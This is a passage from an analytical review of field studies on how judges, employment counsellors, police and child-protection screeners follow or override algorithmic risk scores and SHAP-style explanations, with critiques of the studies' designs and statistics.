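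Selten and colleagues call the officers' behaviour confirmation bias, but an unbiased officer would also trust a recommendation more when it matched her own judgement. Suppose an officer picks the right one of two locations 80% of the time, a tool does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the tool is right only about 37% of the time, so the officer should keep her own answer. If the tool were right 90% of the time overall, it would be right in about 69% of disagreements, so she should switch to its answer. Whether confirmation is an error therefore depends on how accurate the tool and the official are. The police experiment could not show whether the officers were making an error, because neither location was the correct one.

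Confirmation has drawbacks even when it is sensible. In the first version of the example, the officer and the tool are both wrong in 6% of cases, and in those cases their agreement makes her more confident in a mistake. Selten and colleagues worry that officers will leave a tool's errors uncorrected when those errors match their own biases, and that even a fair and accurate tool will do little to change their minds.

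### Why stated trust is a poor guide to reliance

Two of the experiments on explanations relied heavily on ratings of trust. Trust ratings can rise because people have become better at recognising good advice or because they have become more credulous, and the ratings alone do not distinguish between these causes.

Conformity may also lead people to follow a tool they do not trust. One of the eight judges often followed PSA recommendations that seemed to ask too much of the defendant, because the judge believed the court's trainers had asked judges to follow them. One of the researchers attended the training and heard a weaker message, that judges kept their discretion but nobody could evaluate the PSA if they never followed it.

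Officials may also misreport how much a tool influences them. One judge claimed to rely mostly on the facts of the case but also described accepting the recommendation when the score was very low or very high. Yacoby and colleagues point out that judges have a motive to play down the PSA's influence, because admitting it could threaten their autonomy and professional status. They add that people are generally poor at describing their own reasoning, so the judges may have believed what they said.

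A direct test would record each official's first judgement, include some wrong scores, and compare how often officials follow those scores with and without an explanation. It would need far more decisions than most of these studies collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 385 decisions on wrong scores in each group, and more if each official made several of those decisions. The eight judges made about 35 decisions in total.

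## A field experiment with employment counsellors

A public employment service in the European Union ran a large trial in which counsellors made thousands of decisions about real jobseekers, some with explanations and some without. Researchers later found out who was still unemployed. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations made decisions worse, especially when the explanations contradicted what counsellors believed.

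### How the trial worked

People who lose their jobs must register with this service to receive benefits. The counsellor who registers them has to rate their risk of long-term unemployment (a year or more of involuntary unemployment) as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors in six job centres made these ratings with help from the agency's 95-input model.

In three centres, 77 counsellors saw the model's probability and its category. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw the SHAP list of six inputs. For a high-risk prediction, these were the inputs that had raised the risk most. Counsellors could keep the tool's category or replace it with their own, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers collected the outcomes in December 2021.

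Internal rules required counsellors in both groups to look at an older model's rating too, so neither group depended on the new tool alone. The papers do not name the country, but it is probably Portugal. The screens are in Portuguese, and *Data Science vs. Humans* (Lavado, 2024) introduces Lavado, one of the trial's researchers, as a partner of the Portuguese employment institute.

### Finding out what counsellors believed

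To study conflict with prior beliefs, the researchers first inferred those beliefs from the decisions of counsellors who saw no explanations. They used LASSO, a kind of regression that drops weak predictors. They ran one regression to find which facts about a jobseeker were associated with a high-risk prediction, and another to find which were associated with a counsellor lowering, keeping or raising the tool's rating. The table shows some of the coefficients, with a dash where LASSO dropped the fact.

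| Fact about the jobseeker | Link with a high-risk prediction | Link with a counsellor lowering the rating |
|---|---|---|
| College education | 0.127 | 0.464 |
| Receives a social integration subsidy | 1.163 | – |
| Aged over 56 | 0.518 | – |
| Left last job by mutual agreement | 0.347 | – |
| Has a personal employment plan | – | 0.196 |
| Was a student | – | 0.099 |

College education was the only factor on which counsellors clearly departed from the model. The model tended to rate graduates as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. Wan and colleagues conclude that counsellors thought a degree protected people from long-term unemployment.

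That is plausible, but an override is indirect evidence of what a counsellor believes. A counsellor who thought a degree made no difference would also lower many graduates' ratings, because she would think the model had added risk for an irrelevant fact. Also, counsellors can only lower a high rating, so any fact that often leads to one gives them more ratings to lower. The regression, as the paper describes it, does not hold the tool's rating constant.

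The list of beliefs differs in the 2022 companion paper, where Wan and colleagues also linked the social integration subsidy to lowered ratings, although the subsidy was the model's strongest sign of high risk. With that list, the trial would have had a second conflict between the beliefs and the model.

### Accuracy on high-risk predictions

The main analysis covers 5,728 cases in which the tool predicted high risk. A counsellor who kept the rating was right if the person became long-term unemployed, and one who lowered it was right if the person did not. The researchers estimated

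$$\text{Accuracy} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 E + \gamma_2 C + \gamma_3 (E \times C) + \gamma_4\,\text{Risk score} + \text{quarter}$$

where *E* is 1 in the centres with explanations. *C* is 1 if college education was among the six inputs listed or, in the other centres, would have been. The term *γ*₁ is the effect of explanations when college education was not on the list, and *γ*₃ is the additional effect when it was.

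Explanations lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points (standard error 1.5) when the list did not include college education. When it did, accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points (standard error 3.0), for a total of 13.9. A ratio of one to two implies that the list included college education in roughly a quarter of the cases, so the average loss was about six points.

Wan and colleagues attribute the loss to misdirected attention. For example, a counsellor might assess a 58-year-old graduate who left her last job by mutual agreement. The screen lists the client's degree as a reason for high risk, which the counsellor thinks is absurd. The counsellor focuses on the degree and lowers the rating without giving enough weight to the client's age or how she left her job. A counsellor who saw only the score would have had no individual factor to dispute and might have considered the whole file.

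### Bad overrides

A second regression separated the ratings that counsellors kept from those they lowered. Adding up its coefficients gives the percentage-point difference in accuracy between centres with and without explanations.

| | College education not listed | College education listed |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor kept the high rating | −2.4 | −7.3 |
| Counsellor lowered it | +2.3 | −19.2 |

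The loss was largest when counsellors lowered a rating whose explanation mentioned college education. In these cases it was 16.6 points greater than the other effects would predict (*p* < 0.01). Lowering a correct rating is under-reliance on the tool, the opposite of the usual concern about risk scores. A lower rating can also mean less help for the jobseeker.

Counsellors without explanations made overrides that were about 27 points more accurate when college education would have been on the list than when it would not. Their view of graduates therefore seems to have contained some useful information, or at least to have done less harm than their other reasons for overriding. In the centres with explanations, this advantage was only about five points.

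The comparison has a weakness, however, because the experiment randomised who saw explanations but could not randomise who overrode. Counsellors made that choice after seeing the explanation, so the overrides in the two groups may involve different kinds of jobseeker. The ratings that counsellors kept also became less accurate when college education was listed, although that additional drop was not significant. Decisions to keep and to override ratings would both get worse if counsellors simply became poorer at choosing which graduates' ratings to lower.

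Neither paper by Wan and colleagues reports how often counsellors overrode the tool, but the two regressions together give some indication. If the groups had similar risk scores and counsellors without explanations lowered 20% of the ratings in cases involving college education, the regressions imply that counsellors with explanations lowered about 35%. Explanations would then have led to more overrides as well as worse ones. This calculation is rough, and the two rates could be equal if both were around 55%.

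### Six centres

The researchers assigned whole job centres to the two groups because they could not assign individual counsellors for technical reasons. This is the trial's most serious weakness, because each centre has its own managers, habits and local job market, which affect everyone who registers there. As a test of whether explanations changed overall accuracy, the trial is closer to a comparison of six units than of 5,728.

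The 2024 paper mentions no adjustment for this, and its standard error of 1.5 points is about what one would get by treating every jobseeker as independent. But if accuracy varied between centres with a standard deviation of three points even without explanations, two randomly chosen groups of three centres would typically differ by about 2.4 points, and a difference of 3.5 points would not be unusual.

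The further 10.4 points are more reliable because they come from comparing cases within the same centres, so a centre being worse overall cannot explain them. They could still arise if a centre were worse at judging graduates in particular, perhaps because its local graduates have unusual prospects. If the true standard error were 1.8 times the reported one, even this result would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

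The 2022 paper has the same problem in a different form. To test whether chance could explain their findings, Wan and colleagues drew at random from the individual observations, as if they had assigned each jobseeker separately. But they assigned whole centres, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that reshuffled centres could never give a *p*-value below 0.05, however large the effect.

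Randomising so few centres also cannot reliably make the groups alike. Counsellors in the two groups were similar in age, education, tenure and gender, but the number of candidates they saw each month differed significantly (*p* = 0.04). One centre accounted for 62% of all registrations in the group without explanations, so anything unusual about that centre could have strongly affected the results.

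### The pandemic and the effect of help

Someone who registered in October 2019 spent much of the following year looking for work during the pandemic, and people who registered later were affected for longer. Accuracy was about eight points higher for high-risk cases from the first half of 2020 than for those from the end of 2019, probably because more people stayed out of work and so more high ratings proved correct.

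The regression accounts for such a change if it was the same everywhere, but not if the pandemic hurt some centres' job markets more than others or affected graduates differently in different places. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion about worse decisions to the trial period.

Another difficulty is that ratings can affect outcomes. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, describe a tool meant to help counsellors assign support. If the support works, a jobseeker whose rating was lowered may have stayed unemployed because she didn't receive it, and the override would look worse than it was. Likewise, if a jobseeker kept a high rating and found work through a training course, the rating would count as an error. This would have happened in both groups, but it would bias the comparison if counsellors with explanations overrode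 more often.

### Confidence when the explanation matches

The 2022 paper examines confirmation, the counterpart of conflict. Wan and colleagues identified the seven facts that best predicted counsellors' final ratings and treated them as the counsellors' beliefs. They counted how many of the seven appeared among the six inputs in the explanation. The largest contrast was between cases with at least four matches and those with none. Average confidence on the five-point scale was as follows:

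| | No matches | Four or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| Score and category only | 3.878 | 3.734 |
| With explanations | 3.628 | 3.768 |
| Difference | −0.250 | +0.034 |

The gap between the two differences is 0.284 points, which the paper presents as a rise in relative confidence when explanations match beliefs. Most of the gap comes from the left-hand column, because counsellors were much less confident when the explanation contained nothing they expected but hardly more confident when it matched. The gap falls to 0.078 points if the comparison cases are allowed to have one match, and to 0.028 if they are allowed to have two.

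It is doubtful whether the seven facts were the counsellors' beliefs. Counsellors made their final ratings after seeing the tool's, so a list based on those final ratings partly reflects the tool's. The researchers acknowledge this but assume the effect is small. Yet five of the seven facts are also among the nine that best predicted the model's high-risk ratings in the 2024 paper. A case with no matches may be one in which the model's rating rested on unusual factors, and a counsellor could sensibly be less sure about it.

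College education is a problem here too, because the two papers classify it differently and their results differ accordingly. For lowered ratings, the 2022 paper counts a degree in the explanation as a match, whether it raised or reduced the predicted risk, because counsellors often lowered graduates' ratings. The 2024 paper treats a degree listed as a reason for high risk as a conflict. In the 2022 paper, matches were associated with higher confidence among counsellors who lowered a rating. In the 2024 paper, counsellors who lowered a high rating were slightly less confident with an explanation that listed college education than without one (by 0.06 points), while those who kept the rating were more confident (by 0.17).

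The two papers used different cases and different lists of facts, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But to predict how officials will react, a definition of "confirmation" has to take direction into account. If the 2024 figures are right, the counsellors who made the worst overrides were a little less confident, which is at least a sensible pattern.

### Whether the conflict caused the harm

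Only one input in the trial, having a degree, conflicted with counsellors' beliefs, and the researchers identified it in the same data they used to measure its effect. Graduates differ from other jobseekers in many ways, including the jobs they look for and how long they can afford to wait, so listing a degree may have harmed decisions for a reason unrelated to beliefs. Researchers could test this by hiding a conflicting input from a random half of the explanations, or by comparing several inputs that conflict with beliefs to varying extents.

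An earlier report from the project, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions and a small positive effect on confidence. This need not conflict with the later results. The six centres recorded about 45,000 registrations during the trial, and the 5,728 high-risk predictions would be about 13% of them if the tool assessed everyone. A loss of six points in those cases alone would lower overall accuracy by less than one point. That loss would still matter, because the tool is meant to find high-risk jobseekers.

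The same report attributes what happened to a mix of trust, aversion to algorithms, experts' rules of thumb and changing conditions. Some overrides may have had little to do with any particular input. A case study of the Portuguese institute, *Human-Machine Systems vs. the Unemployment Spell*, includes the remark that front-office counsellors "do not want to lose their power". In a possible parallel outside government, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) raise a similar concern from a field study of a large fashion company, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*.

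An explanation that provokes a counsellor to disagree with the score might improve her decision if she has valuable information that the tool lacks. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have such information about jobseekers. In other cases the tool may be the better guide. Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, cite research by Arni and Schiprowski in which profiling helped people leave unemployment sooner when the score was more optimistic than the caseworker. In the trial with explanations, the tool was instead more pessimistic than the counsellors about graduates.

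Wan and colleagues seem too pessimistic in thinking that an organisation cannot know in advance whether such conflicts will help or harm. An agency could check in its past records whether graduates with high scores stayed unemployed as often as the model predicted, and tell counsellors the answer before they used the tool. This would also address why the model's prediction differs from a counsellor's, a question that a SHAP list leaves open. According to MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, experts such as child welfare screeners care more about this question than about how a model works. The list showed counsellors that a degree had raised the score, but not why graduates might be at greater risk. The counsellors also received no feedback on whether their ratings were right, so they had little chance to discover when their view of graduates was better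 than the model's.

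## Records from courts and child protection agencies that use scores

The employment trial compared counsellors who had explanations with counsellors who did not. Most studies of risk scores in real work instead compare officials who had a score with officials who had none, and those with scores usually got no explanation of individual scores. These studies can measure how closely officials follow scores in decisions about real defendants and children, and therefore how much over-reliance there is to correct, but not whether explanations would correct it.

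Many studies of these records also measure only decisions. If judges release more people after a state introduces a score, the score has probably affected their decisions. Whether the decisions got better depends on what those people go on to do, and on what the people still in jail would have done if released.

### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

Kentucky's judges had a risk tool before they had any recommendation based on it, so researchers can study the recommendation separately from the tool. The tool was a checklist that gave up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged incident, and could mention the risk level, which was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge never heard the point total and decided in a few minutes.

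In June 2011, a new state law made the risk level a compulsory part of the call and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period in which the checklist did not change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had set no money bail in only 32% of cases. The law therefore recommended release without money bail nearly three times as often as judges had been granting it.

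Albright compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing, and found that decisions without money bail rose by 50%. A second comparison, of cases just above and below the 14-point line, showed a rise of about 40%. Part of that rise could come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law made officers report it. To account for these judges, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not, and estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After this adjustment, the recommendation by itself raised decisions without money bail by 30–40% in cases near the 14-point line.

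That is a large effect, but a 50% rise from about 31% gives 47%, so judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

Most judges learned nothing new about risk from the recommendation, because they already knew the level. Albright suggests that it changed how much blame they expected if a defendant they had treated leniently missed court or committed a crime. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

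$$\Pr(m)\times c_m > \Pr(d)\times c_d$$

where *m* is misconduct after a lenient decision, *d* is detention because the defendant cannot pay, and *c* is the cost of each to the judge. Suppose a judge sees a 20% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail. If misconduct would cost her 10 units of blame and detention 3, she compares 2.0 with 1.5 and sets money bail. If a recommendation to be lenient cuts the blame to 6, she compares 1.2 with 1.5 and lets the defendant go, although her estimate of the risk has not moved.

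The clearest support comes from people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see that these defendants were low risk without a tool. In the previous version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the share of lenient decisions in this group still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. But she did not measure blame directly, and judges may simply have thought they should follow the legislature's recommendation. Either way, explaining the score would have made little difference, because the judges were not responding to new information about the defendant.

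The 2024 version also examined race. Before the law took effect, judges set no money bail for 31% of white defendants and 30% of black defendants. The recommendation raised these shares by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so if every judge had followed the recommendation, they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get a lenient decision, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

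Most of the difference arose between judges. When Albright's analysis accounted for judges responding differently to the law, the racial difference in the effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4.1 points less. Megan Stevenson first studied the reform in 2018, comparing trends before and after it, and found a similar pattern between courts. A statewide gap can therefore grow even if every judge treats black and white defendants with the same score alike. The abstract of Albright's 2025 version no longer mentions race, so this result is perhaps less settled than the main one.

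### Sentencing and immigration detention

When sentencing some offenders, judges in Virginia see a risk assessment meant to identify people who have less need of jail or prison. *Judging Risk* reports that judges' use of it varied widely, even though others had held it up as a national model, and that a survey found judges divided about using risk assessment in sentencing. In case studies of Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) likewise stress that the effects of these tools depend on how judges use them. According to Albright, their later work suggests that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same score.

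An older study comes closer to measuring over-reliance, although it concerns sentencing guidelines, not risk scores. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Albright reports that mistakenly high and mistakenly low recommendations both affected the sentences judges gave. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) add in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the Maryland judges in this research tended to go along with mistakes that favoured violent offenders and to discount mistakes in the other direction.

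Release rates from immigration detention fell by half after US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its tool, according to research by Hausman (2024) that Albright describes. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not be the only cause of the fall.

These effects are smaller than the tools' advocates hoped. Albright cites a simulation in which an algorithm making bail decisions on its own could have cut the jail population by 42% with no increase in crime. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the research, when judges kept the final say, tools reduced incarceration much less than expected or not at all, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the tools.

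### Outcomes that nobody observes

Low compliance would be good if judges overrode the tool when it was wrong. They often have information that it lacks. In Kentucky, for example, the judge heard about the alleged incident, and a lawyer may explain why a client missed court. But overrides can also reflect prejudice or irrelevant events. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) that judges become stricter when police have arrested another defendant in the area for violence, even though that arrest has nothing to do with the case before them.

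Court records are rarely enough to determine which of these happened. Suppose 100 defendants have the same low score and a recommendation of release. The judge releases 80, and eight of them (10%) are arrested again. The judge overrides the recommendation for the other 20 and keeps them in jail, where they cannot miss court or commit a crime outside. The table gives three possibilities for what those 20 would have done if released.

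| Arrests among the 20 if released | Rate | What the overrides achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | The judge picked out much riskier people |
| 2 | 10% | The judge did no better than drawing names |
| 1 | 5% | The judge detained safer people than she released |

The records would be identical in all three cases. A researcher who looked only at the people released could not tell a perceptive judge from a prejudiced one. Overrides towards leniency are easier to check, because the defendant is released and the outcome becomes known.

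One way around this is to compare judges who handle similar cases but differ in severity. Suppose a more lenient judge releases 95 out of 100 such defendants and 11 of them are arrested. The extra 15 people account for three extra arrests, a rate of 20%, so the first judge's overrides included some people of above-average risk. This inference requires that cases be assigned to judges at random and that the lenient judge release everyone the stricter judge would release. The comparison gives no information about the five defendants the lenient judge detains.

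A trial in Wisconsin, studied by Imai and colleagues and by Ben-Michael and colleagues, randomised whether judges saw the Public Safety Assessment. Such a trial can show whether seeing the score changed judges' decisions. But researchers need further assumptions to tell whether the decisions improved, because the cases with and without the score both include people who were jailed, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown.

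In child protection, removals are also a flawed check on a tool's scores, because removal is the agency's own decision. Agencies usually remove a child only after an investigation, so a child is unlikely to be removed in the weeks after screeners decide not to investigate, whatever happens at home. If a tool leads an agency to investigate more families of one kind, investigators may find more grounds for removal among those families, and the tool's scores for them will seem accurate.

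### The software fault in Allegheny County

Because of an accident, screeners in Allegheny County saw wrong scores about real children for a period, a situation researchers could not ethically have arranged. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county introduced its screening tool, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017.

At that time the tool estimated, for every child named in a call, the probability of removal from home and the probability of another call to the hotline. It converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score of any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. The screener saw neither reasons for the score nor any of its inputs.

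The fault came from database queries that sometimes gave the tool a zero when the true value was not zero, including for parts of a family's history with child welfare services. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off, and some families wrongly got the mandatory label or wrongly went without it. The main analysis covered 11,802 calls, after excluding cases without a score, cases that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation.

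Screeners investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, but the tool changed which calls they chose. Among families whose correct score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Screeners still overrode the label often, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. They investigated only 66% of the families whose label appeared on screen.

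Screeners overrode the label more often when it was wrong. They investigated 57% of the families who were labeled by mistake, which is the over-reliance rate by the usual definition. But this figure exaggerates the label's influence. Screeners investigated 45% of all calls before the tool existed, so they would have investigated many of these families anyway. A wrong score in this study means one that the tool miscalculated, so some of the children may still have been in danger.

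Scores that were too low misled screeners much less. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

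The results were less encouraging for families whose displayed scores were too high. Outside the top band, screeners investigated them at about the same rate as families who were correctly given the same scores. This is consistent with screeners accepting the inflated scores, but they may just have had less evidence against them. Several old allegations in a file are an obvious reason to doubt a low score, while a thin file is a weaker reason to doubt a high one, because the danger might be new.

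The investigators' findings also support the screeners. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. The share of all investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% before the tool to 21% after it. These figures cover only families whom screeners chose to investigate, so they cannot measure how many children in need of help the screeners missed.

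De-Arteaga and colleagues see these findings as a reason to keep people in charge of such decisions. The evidence is good, but some mismatches arose because records changed after the call, for instance when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation led staff to update the file, the recalculated score could have risen because of the investigation itself, which would make screeners look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes probably affected scores less than the false zeros did.

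It is also unclear whether screeners noticed that particular scores were wrong or had instead formed their own view from the call and the files. They could read the same administrative records that the tool used, and they had learned to do the job without scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open what effect an explanation would have had. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, because a screener who saw "previous referrals: 0" beside a file containing four would have known that something was broken. The pending-charge entry in Mercedes's case was discovered this way. Instead, screeners overrode individual scores and the fault went undetected. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that staff might have trusted a neat summary of the record, stopped reading the record itself, and so missed more of the children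 whose scores were too low.

### Racial gaps in child protection

De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked for racial differences in how Allegheny's screeners used the score. After the county introduced the tool, screeners investigated slightly fewer calls about black children and slightly more about white children. Among families whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose for both groups, a little more for white children. The rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. The study therefore found no sign of the pattern seen in Kentucky, where uneven use of a recommendation widened the racial gap.

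Two later studies of child welfare decisions seem at first to disagree about whether the algorithm or the workers using it reduced racial disparities. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) summarises both. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) found that Allegheny's tool reduced the gaps between black and white children in investigations, case openings and removals. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that workers reduced the racial disparities in the algorithm's decisions.

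The findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. In a hypothetical agency, workers alone would investigate black children 12 percentage points more often than white children, the tool alone would produce a gap of 15 points, and workers who use the tool would produce a gap of 8. Since 8 is smaller than both other gaps, one study could find that the tool narrowed the workers' gap while another found that the workers narrowed the tool's. Someone deciding whether to introduce a score needs the comparison with workers alone, while someone deciding whether to replace workers' judgment with the score needs the comparison with the tool alone. Neither comparison shows what the gap should be, which depends on how many children in each group are in danger. Laboratory experiments, which found conflicting racial patterns in how lay people use scores, do not help to choose between these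 accounts.

### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

The newest of these studies concerns a large county in the western United States, where small teams led by a supervisor meet for an hour to review up to four reports of abuse or neglect. For each report, a team can decide to take no action, refer the family for an informal assessment, or order a formal investigation that can put a parent on a state register. In December 2021, the county gave the teams a tool that used 460 facts to predict whether the county would remove a child from home within two years. The tool displayed a score from 1 to 20 and a coloured risk category. By design, it did not use the current allegation.

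Haim and Vaithianathan compared decisions made with and without the score, which could appear only in morning meetings because of a technical limitation. Their data included about 130,000 observations (one for each child in each report) from October 2020 to September 2023. They conclude that the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some families from the formal track to the informal one, but had no such effect on high-risk families. They add that the effects faded after the first months.

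The study's regressions use fewer observations than its headline number suggests. The main regression on screening has 6,845, and the regressions on whether the score was available have about 22,800. The table shows the change in the chance of any assessment or investigation, in percentage points, calculated by adding the coefficients from the versions with the most controls.

| Risk category | Team consulted the score | Score was available |
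|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

The left-hand column shows larger reductions for low- and medium-risk families, but teams could choose whether to consult the score and may have done so in cases that were already different. Whether the score was available is a fairer test because teams did not control it. On that test, the effect on low-risk families is only about four points. The clearest result, which Haim and Vaithianathan play down, is that high-risk families became 8.5 points more likely to get a response, compared with very low-risk families, when the score was available (standard error 3.2).

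The comparison between morning and afternoon meetings is doubtful. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the gap between morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool arrived. But they say this design was impossible because unreliable timestamps prevented them from telling the earlier morning and afternoon meetings apart. We therefore don't know whether morning and afternoon teams made similar decisions before the tool arrived. Afterward, morning teams acted on 48% of reports and afternoon teams on 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both. A score that mainly reduced responses to low-risk reports could not explain why morning teams acted more often.

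Other results change direction between tables. In one sample, teams that consulted the score acted on more reports than teams that did not (46% against 39%), but in the main regression sample they acted on fewer. Removals within 75 days were almost three times as common when teams had consulted the score, but these rates are based on about 16 removed children in one group and 10 in the other.

The fading is hard to assess because the paper has no table of effects by period. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams may have learned from the tool or learned to disregard it. Teams consulted the score more often over time, so if the effect did fade, it was not because they had stopped looking. The tool may also have become less accurate after the pandemic changed how people reported abuse.

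As in Kentucky, the way the agency presented a prediction, here as a risk category, may have affected decisions separately from the prediction itself. Haim and Vaithianathan compared cases whose predicted probabilities fell just below and just above each boundary between categories. Cases just inside the red (very high) category had more investigations, including more formal ones, than cases just inside the orange (high) category, although the underlying risk was nearly the same. Most other boundaries made no difference, and the one between very low and low risk had the opposite of the expected effect.

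Haim and Vaithianathan also argue that following the score would have predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. That may be true, but only the tool was meant to predict removals. The teams had to decide whether the current allegation met the legal standard for a response, using facts the tool never received.

### Injuries as an independent outcome

Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided several of these difficulties by running a randomised field trial in a similar setting. Haim and Vaithianathan write that, in the trial, access to a risk tool made the agency's interventions more accurate, reduced the number of child injuries that hospitals reported, and narrowed racial and socio-economic gaps in intervention.

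Hospital records of child injuries are more persuasive evidence than a rise in case openings or a fall in removals, because they do not depend on the decision that the trial tested. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not a screener has investigated the family, so researchers can follow the children whom the agency left alone as well as those it visited. However, some injuries never reach a hospital, and neglect often causes no injury.

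Results are less favourable for tools used after an investigation has begun. Haim and Vaithianathan cite Parker and colleagues (2022), who found that investigations of poorer families increased in some counties of one state, while disparities fell in others. Eiermann (2024) analysed data from 121 counties and found smaller racial gaps but possibly more intervention in low-income families, and no clear reduction in later assessments for maltreatment.

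## Interviews and investigations on why officials follow or resist a score

Kentucky judges set money bail in about half of the cases where the state recommended against it, and Allegheny County screeners did not investigate a third of the families labeled "mandatory". The records behind these figures rarely include the officials' reasons. Interviews and investigations have uncovered some of those reasons, many of which concern working rules more than the score, such as who must approve an override and who takes the blame if the case ends badly.

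### What an override costs the official

Agreeing with a score is usually less work than overriding it. Judges in New Jersey and Kentucky have to give a reason for an override, and Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the county also wrote guidelines to strongly encourage investigations of the highest-scoring calls. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites research in which frontline workers did seek a supervisor's approval when they thought the algorithm was wrong.

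Blame can matter more than paperwork. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *q* that a score is wrong. Following a wrong score costs her *F* in blame, overriding a right one costs her *O*, and any override costs her *K* in extra work or awkwardness. She will override only if

$$q > \frac{O + K}{F + O}$$

The figures in the table are invented.

| Working rules | *F* | *O* | *K* | Doubt needed for an override |
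|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no extra work | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, written reason | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
| Less blame for following the tool, written reason | 4 | 10 | 1 | 79% |
| The same, and a manager counts overrides | 4 | 10 | 2 | 86% |

An explanation that raised her doubts from 30% to 70% would change her decision under the first two sets of rules but not under the last two, where she would show conformity by agreeing with a score she thought was probably wrong. Conclusive evidence could still change her decision. The false pending charge in Mercedes's case, for example, would have raised most judges' doubts to nearly 100%. Working rules like these therefore weaken the effect of explanations that only cast doubt on a score, as most feature attributions do.

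Expected blame can lead officials either to override a score or to follow it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) quotes a public-sector participant who found an algorithm's mistake harder to justify than a human one. For an official in that position, *F* would be larger than *O*, and she would override readily. In Albright's account of Kentucky, by contrast, a judge who followed the state's recommendation could expect less blame for a bad outcome. The difference may depend on whether a legislature or an employer has publicly endorsed the tool.

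Managers who track how often officials agree with a score can also provoke resistance. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) summarises fieldwork by Sarah Brayne with Los Angeles police officers and by Angèle Christin with prosecutors and judges. Both groups feared that managers would use predictive tools to monitor their performance and limit their discretion. Some responded by stalling or by spoiling the data that went into the system, which a manager who saw only the agreement rate might miss.

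### Low override rates in Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry has run VioGén since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police fill in a questionnaire and the system rates the risk of another attack on five levels, from negligible to extreme. The level affects how much protection she gets. Spanish officials told the New York Times in 2024 that officers accepted the rating about 95% of the time. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms and campaigns on them, gave the same figure in 2022, though it had no access to the system.

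According to Eticas, officers could raise a rating but not lower it. If so, some of the 95% agreement would be compulsory, because an officer who thought a rating was too high could not record her disagreement. She could raise a rating she thought was too low, but this would commit her colleagues to more protection work. The figure comes from officials and doesn't show how many officers agreed because they were convinced.

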